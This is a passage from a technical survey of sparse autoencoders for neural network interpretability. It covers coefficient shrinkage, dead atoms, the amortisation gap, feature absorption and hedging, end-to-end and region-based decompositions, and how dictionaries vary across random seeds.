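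*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured shrinkage in autoencoders trained on a toy network by keeping each autoencoder's choice of active atoms and re-optimising only their coefficients. In autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, this raised the coefficients by 22.5 per cent on average and reduced the error by 91 per cent. In TopK autoencoders, it changed the average size of the coefficients by only 0.05 per cent but reduced the error by 65 per cent. TopK therefore removed the systematic bias, but its individual coefficients were still inaccurate.

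TopK uses the same number of atoms for every activation, however simple or complex. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) let this number vary in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, and their autoencoder used from one atom to more than 80 per activation. BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. During training, however, an activation's coefficients depend on which other activations are in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues used one fixed threshold for all atoms, equal to the smallest coefficient kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

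JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each atom and penalises the number of active atoms rather than the size of their coefficients. This number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses a substitute. Researchers also can't set the number directly, so they have to try several penalty strengths.

### Dead atoms

In all these versions, an atom can be inactive, with a coefficient of zero, on every input. Neither the atom nor its reading vector then gets a gradient from the reconstruction error. In large dictionaries this can affect most atoms. Gao and colleagues count an atom as dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90 per cent of atoms were dead when no countermeasures were used. They also cite an autoencoder by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million atoms were alive.

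Anthropic revived dead atoms by resampling them. At four points in training, its researchers took each atom that had been inactive for 12,500 steps and pointed it along a randomly drawn activation, favouring activations that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. They gave the new reading vector only a fifth of the usual length so that the atom would respond weakly at first and have little effect on the others. The atom's new starting direction therefore depends on the random seed.

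Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that trains dead atoms to reconstruct the residual that the live atoms leave. It uses the dead atoms with the highest encoder values, usually 512 of them, and gives them a gradient again. The researchers also set each reading vector equal to its atom at the start of training. With both measures, only 7 per cent of atoms were dead in a dictionary of 16 million, trained on GPT-4. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the auxiliary loss to dictionaries that cover several layers at once.

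Some atoms are nearly dead, meaning that they activate only rarely. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on artificial data, BatchTopK left more dead atoms when only 15 atoms were active per input, despite the auxiliary loss. These atoms still activated occasionally, which the paper interprets as a sign that training had settled in a poor local minimum. Anthropic found a cluster of atoms that were active about once in 10 million inputs. Almost none were interpretable, and Anthropic concluded that they were an artefact of training.

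### The amortisation gap

More training can't eliminate the amortisation gap, which is the difference between the one-pass encoder's coefficients and the best sparse ones. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that one linear layer followed by a ReLU can't recover all sparse coefficients if the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions and two or more atoms can be active at once. This holds even when the correct coefficients are unique and another algorithm could find them.

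The three vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, used earlier to compare dictionary learning with PCA, illustrate the problem. If coefficients can't be negative and at most two atoms are active, every point in the plane has exactly one set of coefficients. Projecting on w₁ gives 1 for w₁ and −0.5 for each of the other two vectors, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the encoder is correct whenever a single atom is active. For the activation w₁ + w₂, however, the projection on w₁ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, but the first coefficient should be 1.

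No other reading vector fixes this. Let g(a) be the value that the linear part of the encoder computes for the first atom. We need g(w₁) = 1 and g(w₁ + w₂) = 1, so g(w₂) = 0 because g is linear. The same argument with w₃ gives g(w₃) = 0. But the three vectors add up to zero, so g(w₁) must also be 0, which contradicts g(w₁) = 1. TopK fails here too, because it passes on the same linear values for the atoms it keeps.

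The general proof works the same way. The encoder receives each of the K atoms alone, and its linear responses form a K-by-K table. Each coefficient's response to its own atom must be correct, and sums of two atoms force every other response to be exactly zero. The table therefore has rank K, but its rank can be at most d because the activations have only d dimensions.

This is a worst-case result that requires exact recovery of every possible combination, and it doesn't show how large the errors are on typical data. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that an encoder close to the true dictionary identifies the active atoms correctly with high probability. It also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

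Vafaii and colleagues extended the argument to noisy data, where one can at best calculate the probability that an atom is active. If two atoms overlap without being parallel, no function of a single projection gives this probability for every input. They compare the problem to a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the sprinkler doesn't wet the roof. The probability of one cause therefore depends on the evidence for the other. The result applies to ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with its fixed threshold, but not to TopK, where an atom's activity depends on the values of all the other atoms.

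### How much the gap matters

O'Neill and colleagues compared ways of computing the coefficients on artificial data with 16 atoms, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They scored each method by the correlation between true and recovered coefficients. When every method had the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the standard one. Starting from the standard encoder's coefficients and optimising them for each activation gave the highest score. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10 per cent higher than the rest.

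O'Neill and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 Small gave a less clear result. They trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms with a standard encoder, an encoder with a hidden layer, and an iterative algorithm that took 100 steps per batch. Language models described 500 atoms from each dictionary and tested the descriptions on new texts. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two. The iterative algorithm rebuilt activations worst, although it should have had the smallest gap. The researchers say they hadn't optimised it for this scale. The hidden-layer result is indirect evidence against Anthropic's worry that stronger encoders would find features the network can't use. It is indirect because a good description of an atom doesn't prove that the network uses it.

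Replacing a sparse autoencoder's encoder after training does not correct errors in its dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested FISTA as a replacement on artificial data, using combinations of active atoms that had not occurred in training. FISTA recovered the coefficients almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but with the autoencoder's dictionary it did hardly better than the autoencoder's own encoder, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

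In a test with 100 atoms in 47 dimensions, more data didn't help the autoencoders, but a method that used FISTA throughout training improved its correlation with the truth from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 samples. The difference may be because wrong coefficients during training push even correct atoms away from their true directions, as in the two-atom example. Computing the coefficients carefully isn't always enough, though, since with 5,000 atoms the FISTA method also learned a poor dictionary, whose atoms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

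The true atoms of a language model are unknown, so researchers compare methods by how useful their coefficients are. On Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the coefficients to classify texts from eight datasets. FISTA averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy and a TopK autoencoder 94.6, but a linear probe on the raw activations reached 95.6.

Vafaii and colleagues reported larger gains with their iterative method, BeFOND. On the same model, with 524,288 atoms, it scored 0.827 on a test of changing one attribute of a concept without affecting others, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. A second iterative method scored 0.685, and BeFOND also speeds up the learning of rare atoms, so iteration alone doesn't explain BeFOND's advantage.

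Speed is still the main argument for the simple encoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects atoms and then solves for their best coefficients. In a dictionary whose atoms each involve only seven neurons, the two methods' selections overlapped by about 82 per cent. Solving for the coefficients lowered the relative error by 0.024 but was 2.6 times slower. With an ordinary dictionary, it was about 11,000 times slower.

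Which coefficients are best depends on the chosen score. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the usual score treats neighbouring patches of an image as unrelated, so one object may be split among several atoms. They added a term to the score that links the coefficients of neighbouring patches. On artificial data with such links, this improved recovery of the true concepts in 288 of 300 settings.

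### Correct atoms that never activate

An encoder may never activate an atom that points in exactly the right direction. In July 2026, Bal tested how often this happens in a toy network that had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them. He trained two TopK autoencoders on the network's activations, each with 128 atoms, one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. For each of the 22 features, he took the atom with the largest absolute cosine with the feature's direction. He then presented 500 inputs containing only that feature, set the atom's coefficient to zero and measured how much the feature's output fell.

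In the poor autoencoder, this had no effect for 17 of the 22 features (77 per cent) because the atom had never been active. The same happened for 2 of the 22 in the good autoencoder.

The paper's abstract presents the 77 per cent as a share of features whose atom had a cosine of at least 0.90. In the detailed results, the figure is 17 of all 22 features, counting the nearest atom however poor the match, and only one of the 17 is mentioned as above 0.90. When Bal retrained the autoencoders under stricter controls on the computation, 18 features in the poor autoencoder had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.90, and 3 of those atoms (17 per cent) were never active. The 17 per cent is a better estimate of how often a closely matching atom is never active.

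All five failures in the retrained autoencoders occurred because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine when matching atoms to features. The toy network stored some features in nearly opposite directions, such as features 1 and 8, whose cosine was −0.9998, so a single atom was the nearest match for both. The encoder only passes positive values, so this atom was active for feature 1 and never for feature 8. With a signed cosine, none of the five would have counted as a match. The atom matched to features 1 and 8 could still be used for steering, since subtracting it from the activation raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

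The percentages shouldn't be applied to language models. With k = 13 in 8 dimensions, more atoms can be active than there are dimensions, so many different sets of coefficients rebuild the same activation. Dictionaries for language models typically allow far fewer active atoms than dimensions. Bal also used only one seed per autoencoder when retraining, and rounding differences on another operating system changed the number of failures from 3 to 4. He ran a similar test of 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, too few to estimate a rate, and the atom for one of them was never active.

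The reason for the failures does apply to larger models. The cosine compares a direction with a decoder atom, but the encoder determines when that atom is active. Two training runs could therefore produce the same atom but have it active on different inputs.

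## What the method decides and what the network decides

Even if an optimiser always found the dictionary with the best possible score, and the best coefficients for every activation, a researcher would still have to choose the number of atoms, the number that can be active at once, and the score itself. Changing any of these can change which dictionary is best for the same network. Some properties of a dictionary therefore come from these choices, and better training wouldn't remove them.

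### Dictionary size

Larger dictionaries tend to split atoms into more specific ones. Anthropic found one atom for base64 text in a small dictionary and three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If splitting were the only difference, small and large dictionaries would describe the same features at different levels of detail.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving atoms between dictionaries. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 atoms, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Some atoms from a larger dictionary lowered the reconstruction error when added to a smaller one, so they captured something the smaller dictionary missed. Other atoms raised the error, because the smaller dictionary already covered that part of the activation and the sum now included it twice. An atom usually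 lowered the error if its cosine with every atom in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

Of the 1,536 atoms in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half that size. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar atoms in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. A small dictionary therefore omits some information, as well as combining things that a larger one separates.

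Some atoms in the larger dictionaries were similar to several atoms in a smaller one, which suggests that they are combinations of those atoms. A score that rewards sparsity can favour such combinations. Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes, and that every input shows one coloured shape. Six atoms, one for each colour and each shape, can rebuild every activation with two active at a time. Nine atoms, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active at a time. If the dictionary has room for all nine, the score will favour them, even if the network's later layers use colour and shape separately. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the dictionary would need 10,000 atoms for the combinations, compared with 200 for the separate colours and shapes.

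Leask and colleagues also broke atoms down directly by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 atoms of a large dictionary. This autoencoder had 2,304 smaller units and used about four to rebuild each atom. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an atom's units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

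The units account for only 55 per cent of the variance among the atoms, so an atom is not simply the sum of its units. The units closely resemble the atoms of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, so they have no special status, and a different size would presumably give different units.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the general problem of choosing K, the number of atoms in the dictionary. If K is smaller than the number of concepts that matter at a layer, the dictionary must omit some concepts or merge them. If K is larger, some atoms go unused or several represent the same concept. The number of concepts that matter depends on how much detail the researcher wants, and the activations don't determine that.

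### The number of active atoms

If k is too small, the most accurate dictionary can contain the wrong atoms. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions f and g, each of length 1, and that 40 per cent of activations equal f, 40 per cent equal g and 20 per cent equal f + g. With k = 2, atoms along f and g reconstruct every activation perfectly. With k = 1, the activation f + g can use only one of these atoms, so its squared error is 1 and the average over all activations is 0.2.

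If the first atom turns from f towards g by a small angle θ, in radians, the error on the activation f rises from 0 to sin²θ, or about θ². The error on f + g falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ, or about 1 − 2θ. For small angles, θ² is much smaller than 2θ, so the total error falls as soon as the atom starts to turn. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum. The average error is lowest at 22.5 degrees, where it is 0.117.

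Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove a general version of this result for dictionaries whose k is below the true number of active features. They also trained autoencoders on artificial data with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. With k = 5, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. In a smaller test with two active features on average, they set k to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, but training still moved away from it. Atoms took on a positive component of a feature that often occurred with the atom's own feature, or a negative component of one that seldom did.

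Setting k too high also caused mixing, but many atoms remained correct with k = 18 in the larger test, whereas k = 5 affected every atom.

These results undermine the common practice of ranking autoencoders by reconstruction error at the same k. In the test with k = 5, that ranking would place the true dictionary below the wrong one.

Nobody knows the true k for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself by measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms. Atoms that share parts of the same features point in more similar directions, and in the artificial data this average was lowest at the true k. In dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once k fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few atoms also performed best near that value. Many published dictionaries use fewer than 100 active atoms.

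The value k = 200 is only a rough guide. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine barely changed over a wide range of higher values. In another layer, some atoms seemed purer at k = 750 than at 200, and others seemed more mixed. The researchers suspect that k was too high for some atoms and too low for others. If so, no single value suits the whole dictionary.

### When one feature implies another

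Some features occur only together with a more general one. The word "lion", for example, always starts with L. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* uses such cases to distinguish ordinary splitting from feature absorption. In ordinary splitting, an atom for "starts with L" might divide into one for capital L and one for lower-case l, both of which still track the first letter. In absorption, the general atom stays inactive for a few words, and the atoms for those words represent the first letter instead.

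A small calculation shows why. L is the direction for "starts with L" and n is the direction for "lion", again perpendicular and of length 1. If we ignore the rest of the activation, "lamp" produces L and "lion" produces L + n.

| Word | Activation | Coefficients for atoms L and n | Coefficients for atoms L and (L + n)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | L | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| lion | L + n | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

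Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly. But the dictionary with the merged atom represents "lion" with one active atom instead of two, which lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. Perfect optimisation therefore produces the merged atom. A one-pass encoder can also compute that dictionary's coefficients exactly. Projecting on L − n gives 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion", and projecting on √2n gives 0 and 1.41.

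The problem is that the general atom is inactive for a word that starts with L. Comparing the atom with the true direction would not reveal this, because the atom still points in exactly the right direction.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that absorption lowers the score in such hierarchies, and looked for it in language models. In one published dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, an atom that seems to mean "starts with S" is inactive for the word "short", and a second atom, which responds to "short", is active instead. The second atom's cosine with a probe for the letter S is only 0.12, about a fifth of the first atom's. But its coefficient is about five times the first atom's usual coefficient, so it contributes about as much of the S direction.

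To check whether the network uses this contribution, the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set the atom's coefficient to zero. This affected the model's preference for S far more than removing any other atom did. After they removed the part of the atom along the probe's direction, setting the coefficient to zero no longer had a significant effect. The "short" atom therefore carried the information about the first letter.

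Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test misses cases where several atoms share the absorbed part or the general atom is weakly active.

The first-letter atoms were cleanest in dictionaries with about 25 to 100 active atoms, depending on the layer, well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrived at for the same model. The results don't contradict each other, because the dictionaries and tasks differed, but they suggest that the best number of active atoms depends partly on what the atoms are used for.

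A smaller dictionary has less absorption but more feature hedging, in which an atom mixes its own feature with one that has no atom. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, study the extreme case of two features, L and n, and a single atom. If 30 per cent of activations equal L, 10 per cent equal L + n and the rest are zero, an atom along L misses n whenever it occurs, so its average squared error is 0.10. Turning the atom 17 degrees towards n lowers the error to 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix this, because the mixed atom is active on the same inputs as an atom along L.

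To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added 64 atoms to a trained dictionary and continued training. An old atom that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own atom, and so move along the new atom's direction. The old atoms moved more along the new atoms' directions than along random ones at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 atoms. The effect was far larger in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms or fewer.

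Researchers therefore can't avoid both absorption and hedging by changing the dictionary's size. Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to prevent absorption by requiring a short list of atoms to rebuild the activations on its own, and requiring the same of each longer list that includes it. But the short lists are themselves small dictionaries, so hedging is worse in them.

Another such distortion is that the score ignores which image patches are neighbours. Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling an image's patches, together with their coefficients, leaves the usual score unchanged. When they added a spatial term, the atoms matched concepts better on DINOv2, an image model, but reconstruction became worse, mainly in fine spatial detail.

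### Patterns that the network does not use

Better settings might reduce all these distortions. A more general argument concludes that no method can reliably find the network's own features if it looks only at the activations of one layer. It has three premises:

1. Activations contain patterns from the data that the network doesn't use.
2. A method that sees only activations rewards a dictionary for capturing such patterns, whether or not the network uses them.
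3. Later layers determine which directions matter to the network, and the activations of one layer needn't show which ones those are.

The first premise is easy to satisfy. For example, a network might receive two numbers, x and y, and process them independently. If every data point lies on a complicated curve, the activations will reflect that curve, although no computation in the network depends on it.

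An example for the third premise is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². Each neuron applies a ReLU to a different multiple of x plus a constant, and the next layer uses only a single weighted sum of the ten outputs, so only one direction in the layer's activations affects the rest of the network. The activations also vary along other directions, and nothing makes a dictionary single out the one that the next layer uses. A researcher could find that direction here by inspecting the weights, but this would be much harder in a layer that computes thousands of functions with overlapping sets of neurons.

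The dictionary that best fits the activations may differ from the one the network uses. Suppose activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions, and later layers treat this curve as 100 directions, closely spaced where precision matters and far apart elsewhere. A dictionary with 500 atoms might divide the same curve into 500 short segments. It could reconstruct the activations more accurately than the network's 100 directions, and each atom might have a sensible description, but few atoms would match a direction the network uses.

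Activations that lie on a circle are a simple example of how much of such a result comes from K, the number of atoms. With one active atom per activation, 12 evenly spaced atoms leave at most 6.7 per cent of the squared length unexplained, and 24 leave at most 1.7 per cent. Adding atoms keeps reducing the error, so we can't use the error to find the right number. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all the atoms together doesn't change the average error, so two training runs could both reach the lowest possible error and return different atoms.

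Accurate reconstruction and readable descriptions are therefore not enough to tell whether a dictionary has found the network's own directions. This doesn't mean that dictionaries usually miss them. The network's directions might often coincide with prominent patterns in the activations, since training shaped both.

### Using the output to choose the atoms

Researchers often accept that the activations of one layer are not enough to separate the patterns a network uses from those it doesn't, but reply that effects on the output can separate them. If changing an activation along some direction never alters the output, they can discard that direction.

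Braun, Taylor and colleagues built this idea into training in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They replace an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and run the rest of the network as usual. They train this end-to-end autoencoder, still with a sparsity penalty, to keep the network's next-token probabilities close to the original ones, instead of keeping the reconstruction close to the activation.

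The researchers chose three autoencoders with similar effects on GPT-2 Small's predictions and compared them on a middle layer of the network. The last column of the table shows how much the network's prediction loss rose when each autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activation.

| What training preserves | Active atoms per activation | Atoms in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
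| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and the activations of later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end autoencoder needed fewer than half as many active atoms as the ordinary one. Much of what an ordinary autoencoder represents therefore has little effect on the output, as expected from the argument's first two premises. The end-to-end autoencoder also showed less splitting. The average cosine between an atom and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary was 0.17 lower than in the ordinary autoencoder.

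But the network may have reached similar predictions through different computations. When the reconstruction replaced the original activation, the activations in later layers were much further from their original values than with the ordinary autoencoder. Runs with different seeds also found quite different atoms, so many dictionaries can produce nearly the same output.

The version in the last row of the table was meant to prevent this. It kept later activations about as close to the originals as the ordinary autoencoder did, and its atoms were similar across seeds. However, it again rebuilds activations, this time in later layers, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may bring back atoms with little effect on the output.

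The reply is therefore only partly right. Output effects can expose patterns that the network doesn't need, but they don't determine a unique dictionary or remove the incentive for absorption. Using the merged atom for "lion" still reduces the number of active atoms from two to one, and it leaves the output unchanged because it reconstructs the activation exactly.

### Units with more than one dimension

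A dictionary cuts a circle into pieces because each atom is a single direction. An alternative is to let a feature have several dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) calls such a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because one coordinate of a point almost determines the other.

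The study used the atoms of sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features, and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days or months, for example to work out which day comes two days after Monday. This is stronger evidence than the circular shape alone, because it shows that later layers depend on the circle. Ordinary dictionaries can help find a feature that no single atom represents, if researchers work out which atoms belong together.

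Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give up the single list of directions altogether. They divide activation space into regions, each with a centre and its own ten local axes. An activation a in region r is then approximately

a ≈ μᵣ + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z₁₀w₁₀,

where μᵣ is the centre, the w's are the region's axes and the z's are the activation's coordinates along them. An activation between regions gets a weighted mixture. Training adjusts the centres and axes to make the observed activations as probable as possible under this model, which is called a mixture of factor analysers.

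In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one region contains uses of the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centre makes words such as "Association" and "Museum" more likely. The local axes separate sports leagues, committees and historic registers. Rotating these axes within their ten-dimensional subspace gives exactly the same fit, so the method determines the subspace but not the individual axes.

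Shafran and colleagues broke 50 activations into parts, using both a regional decomposition and published sparse autoencoders, and judged whether each part made sense in context. Weighted by length, 96 per cent of the regional decomposition was interpretable, compared with 29 per cent for the autoencoders. This gap probably overstates the difference, because the parts were judged differently. For the local part of the regional decomposition, annotators compared an activation's neighbours with distant points in the same region, whereas for an autoencoder's atom, a language model judged whether a published description fitted the text. Nearby activations also tend to come from similar texts, which made even random directions look meaningful in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT. A region can therefore be easy to describe even if the network does not use it as a unit.

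Tests that intervene on the network are more informative. In one, a method has to isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular fact, such as which continent a place is on. All the methods in the table used labelled examples to select or learn that part. The scores are percentages for Gemma-2-2B.

| Task | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Best method trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
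| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Position of a multiple-choice answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

The centres alone were enough for the three geographical tasks. On the multiple-choice task, removing the local axes cut the score from 80 to 39 per cent, so both the centres and the axes are useful. In steering tests, moving activations towards a region's centre had a median score about twice that of autoencoder atoms on Gemma-2-2B and about a third higher on Llama-3.1-8B, except at one Llama layer. Prompting and a method trained on labelled concepts did better.

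Methods that use regions still depend on the researcher's choices. Shafran and colleagues fixed the number of local axes at ten and trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. With more regions, a larger share of them were narrow, often centred on a single word. A broad theme such as emotions spread over several neighbouring regions. Choosing the number of regions therefore raises the same question about the right level of detail as choosing the number of atoms.

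### Choosing a decomposition for a purpose

A decomposition can be useful even if it differs from the one the network uses. If a dictionary has atoms for "red square" and "red circle" but none for "red", a researcher can still study the influence of redness by combining the effects of both atoms. The result may be correct even if later layers read colour directly. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

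This position's claims are easier to test than claims about the network's own features. A dictionary that helps to classify texts or steer a model does so whatever the true features are. But a dictionary that is useful for one purpose may not be useful for another. An atom for "starts with S" that misses "short" may be good enough for exploring what a layer represents. The same kind of gap in an atom for deception would be serious if someone relied on that atom to monitor a model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that steering with a mixed atom can push several features at once, in combinations that never occurred in training.

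The atoms that matter most for a purpose may also be worse than average. Across hundreds of autoencoders, Zhang and Wang found that the atoms with the largest share of the total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the others. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently active atoms supplied 7.8 per cent of an input's total activation, and in some dictionaries, over 30 per cent. A score averaged over thousands of atoms gives these ten almost no weight, although they appear in a large share of the explanations a researcher would build from the dictionary.

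## What changes when only the seed changes

Training the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce two different dictionaries, even when the dictionary size, the number of active atoms and the score are fixed. The runs differ only in their seed, the number a computer uses to generate a run's random choices. If an atom appears in only one run, those choices may be the reason, but they can't be if it appears whatever the seed.

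### Where chance enters a training run

Training a sparse autoencoder can involve four kinds of random choice:

- Initial weights: each atom starts as a random direction.
- Data order: the texts pass through the network in a shuffled order, and early texts act on atoms that haven't settled yet.
- Batch sampling: training software often keeps a store of activations and draws a random batch from it at each step.
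- Revival of dead atoms: Anthropic's resampling method points each dead atom along a randomly drawn activation.

Even a fixed seed doesn't guarantee identical runs, because computers can differ in how they round numbers.

Most studies of seeds vary only the initial weights, though the seed in Braun and colleagues' study also set the texts. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, drew each batch of 8,192 activations at random from a larger store, but repeated the same draws in every run. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses three seeds for the initial weights and one for the data order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, also kept the order fixed. They warn that this probably makes atoms easier to match and that they haven't tested a different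 order. Published figures may therefore overstate how well fully independent runs would agree.

Either the autoencoder or the network it is trained on can be retrained with a different seed. Retraining the autoencoder leaves the network unchanged, so any new atoms come from the search. Retraining the network may change what it represents and which directions it uses. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses PolyPythia, a collection with ten independently trained language models of each size. The cosine between directions from two networks means little, because the axes of a residual stream are not fixed and two networks could do the same computation with every direction rotated. The experiments below retrain only the autoencoder.

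### How a random start becomes a different dictionary

Reordering a dictionary's atoms gives a separate minimum of the score, and the initial weights largely determine which minimum a run approaches. Let f and g be perpendicular features of length 1, with only one active at a time, and let the dictionary have two atoms. The dictionaries (f, g) and (g, f) both have zero error. Halfway between them, both atoms point along f + g and the dictionary fails to reconstruct half of every activation's squared length, so the score rises between the two minima and is therefore non-convex.

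In this example it doesn't matter which minimum a run reaches, because both minima contain the same atoms. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out that shuffling an autoencoder's atoms together with their reading vectors doesn't change what it computes.

Two runs can learn different features if we add a third feature, h, perpendicular to the others and equally common, but keep only two atoms. The dictionaries (f, g), (f, h) and (g, h) all have an average squared error of 1/3, and no other pair of atoms does better. Two runs could therefore both find a best possible dictionary but share only one atom.

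In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used artificial data to study how dictionary size affects agreement between runs. They matched the atoms of two runs and averaged the cosines of the matched pairs. With 80 atoms for 800 features, the average was 0.60. Having too many atoms also caused disagreement. With 160 atoms for 80 features, the dictionaries contained good matches for the true features, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The spare atoms had no features of their own to represent, and different runs used them differently.

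Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the score's many local optima. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that, given enough data, runs end with the same atoms if training approaches the best score and all dictionaries with that score have the same atoms. If long runs disagree, at least one of these conditions has probably failed, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

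### Matching atoms between runs

Before comparing two dictionaries, a researcher has to decide which atoms in one correspond to which atoms in the other. The table gives the cosines between three atoms from run A and three from run B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each atom of run A with the most similar atom of run B. A1 and A2 both match B1, and A3 matches B2. The average cosine is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.30)/3 = 0.68, and two of the three atoms have a match above 0.7.

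The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.80. The average falls to 0.60, and only one atom has a match above 0.7. A2 can't be paired with its close match, B1, because B1 is already paired with A1.

In large dictionaries, nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm usually agree. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most atoms with their nearest neighbours. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of atoms matched by the two methods overlapped by about 98 per cent. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less compute and gives a result for each atom separately.

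The choice of what to count after matching makes more difference. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three quantities: the average best cosine, the share of atoms whose best cosine is above 0.7, and the share of "shared" atoms. The paper follows Paulo and Belrose in calling an atom shared only if the Hungarian algorithm matches it to the same partner whether comparing atoms or reading vectors, and both cosines are at least 0.7. This stricter rule matters because the reading vector determines when an atom is active.

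### What a cosine of 0.7 means

Two unrelated dictionaries also produce matches, because each atom has thousands of possible partners. The largest cosine between a given atom and K random directions in d dimensions is roughly

√(2 ln K / d).

For K = 16,384 and d = 768, this is √(2 × 9.70/768) ≈ 0.16, slightly above the typical value of 0.14. An average best cosine of 0.15 would therefore not be evidence of agreement.

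The probability that even one of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of at least 0.7 with a given atom is about 10⁻¹¹⁰. Lim and colleagues also tested for chance matches between trained dictionaries by rotating one of them at random, which preserves the angles between its atoms but destroys any link with the other dictionary. No match reached 0.7 after the rotation.

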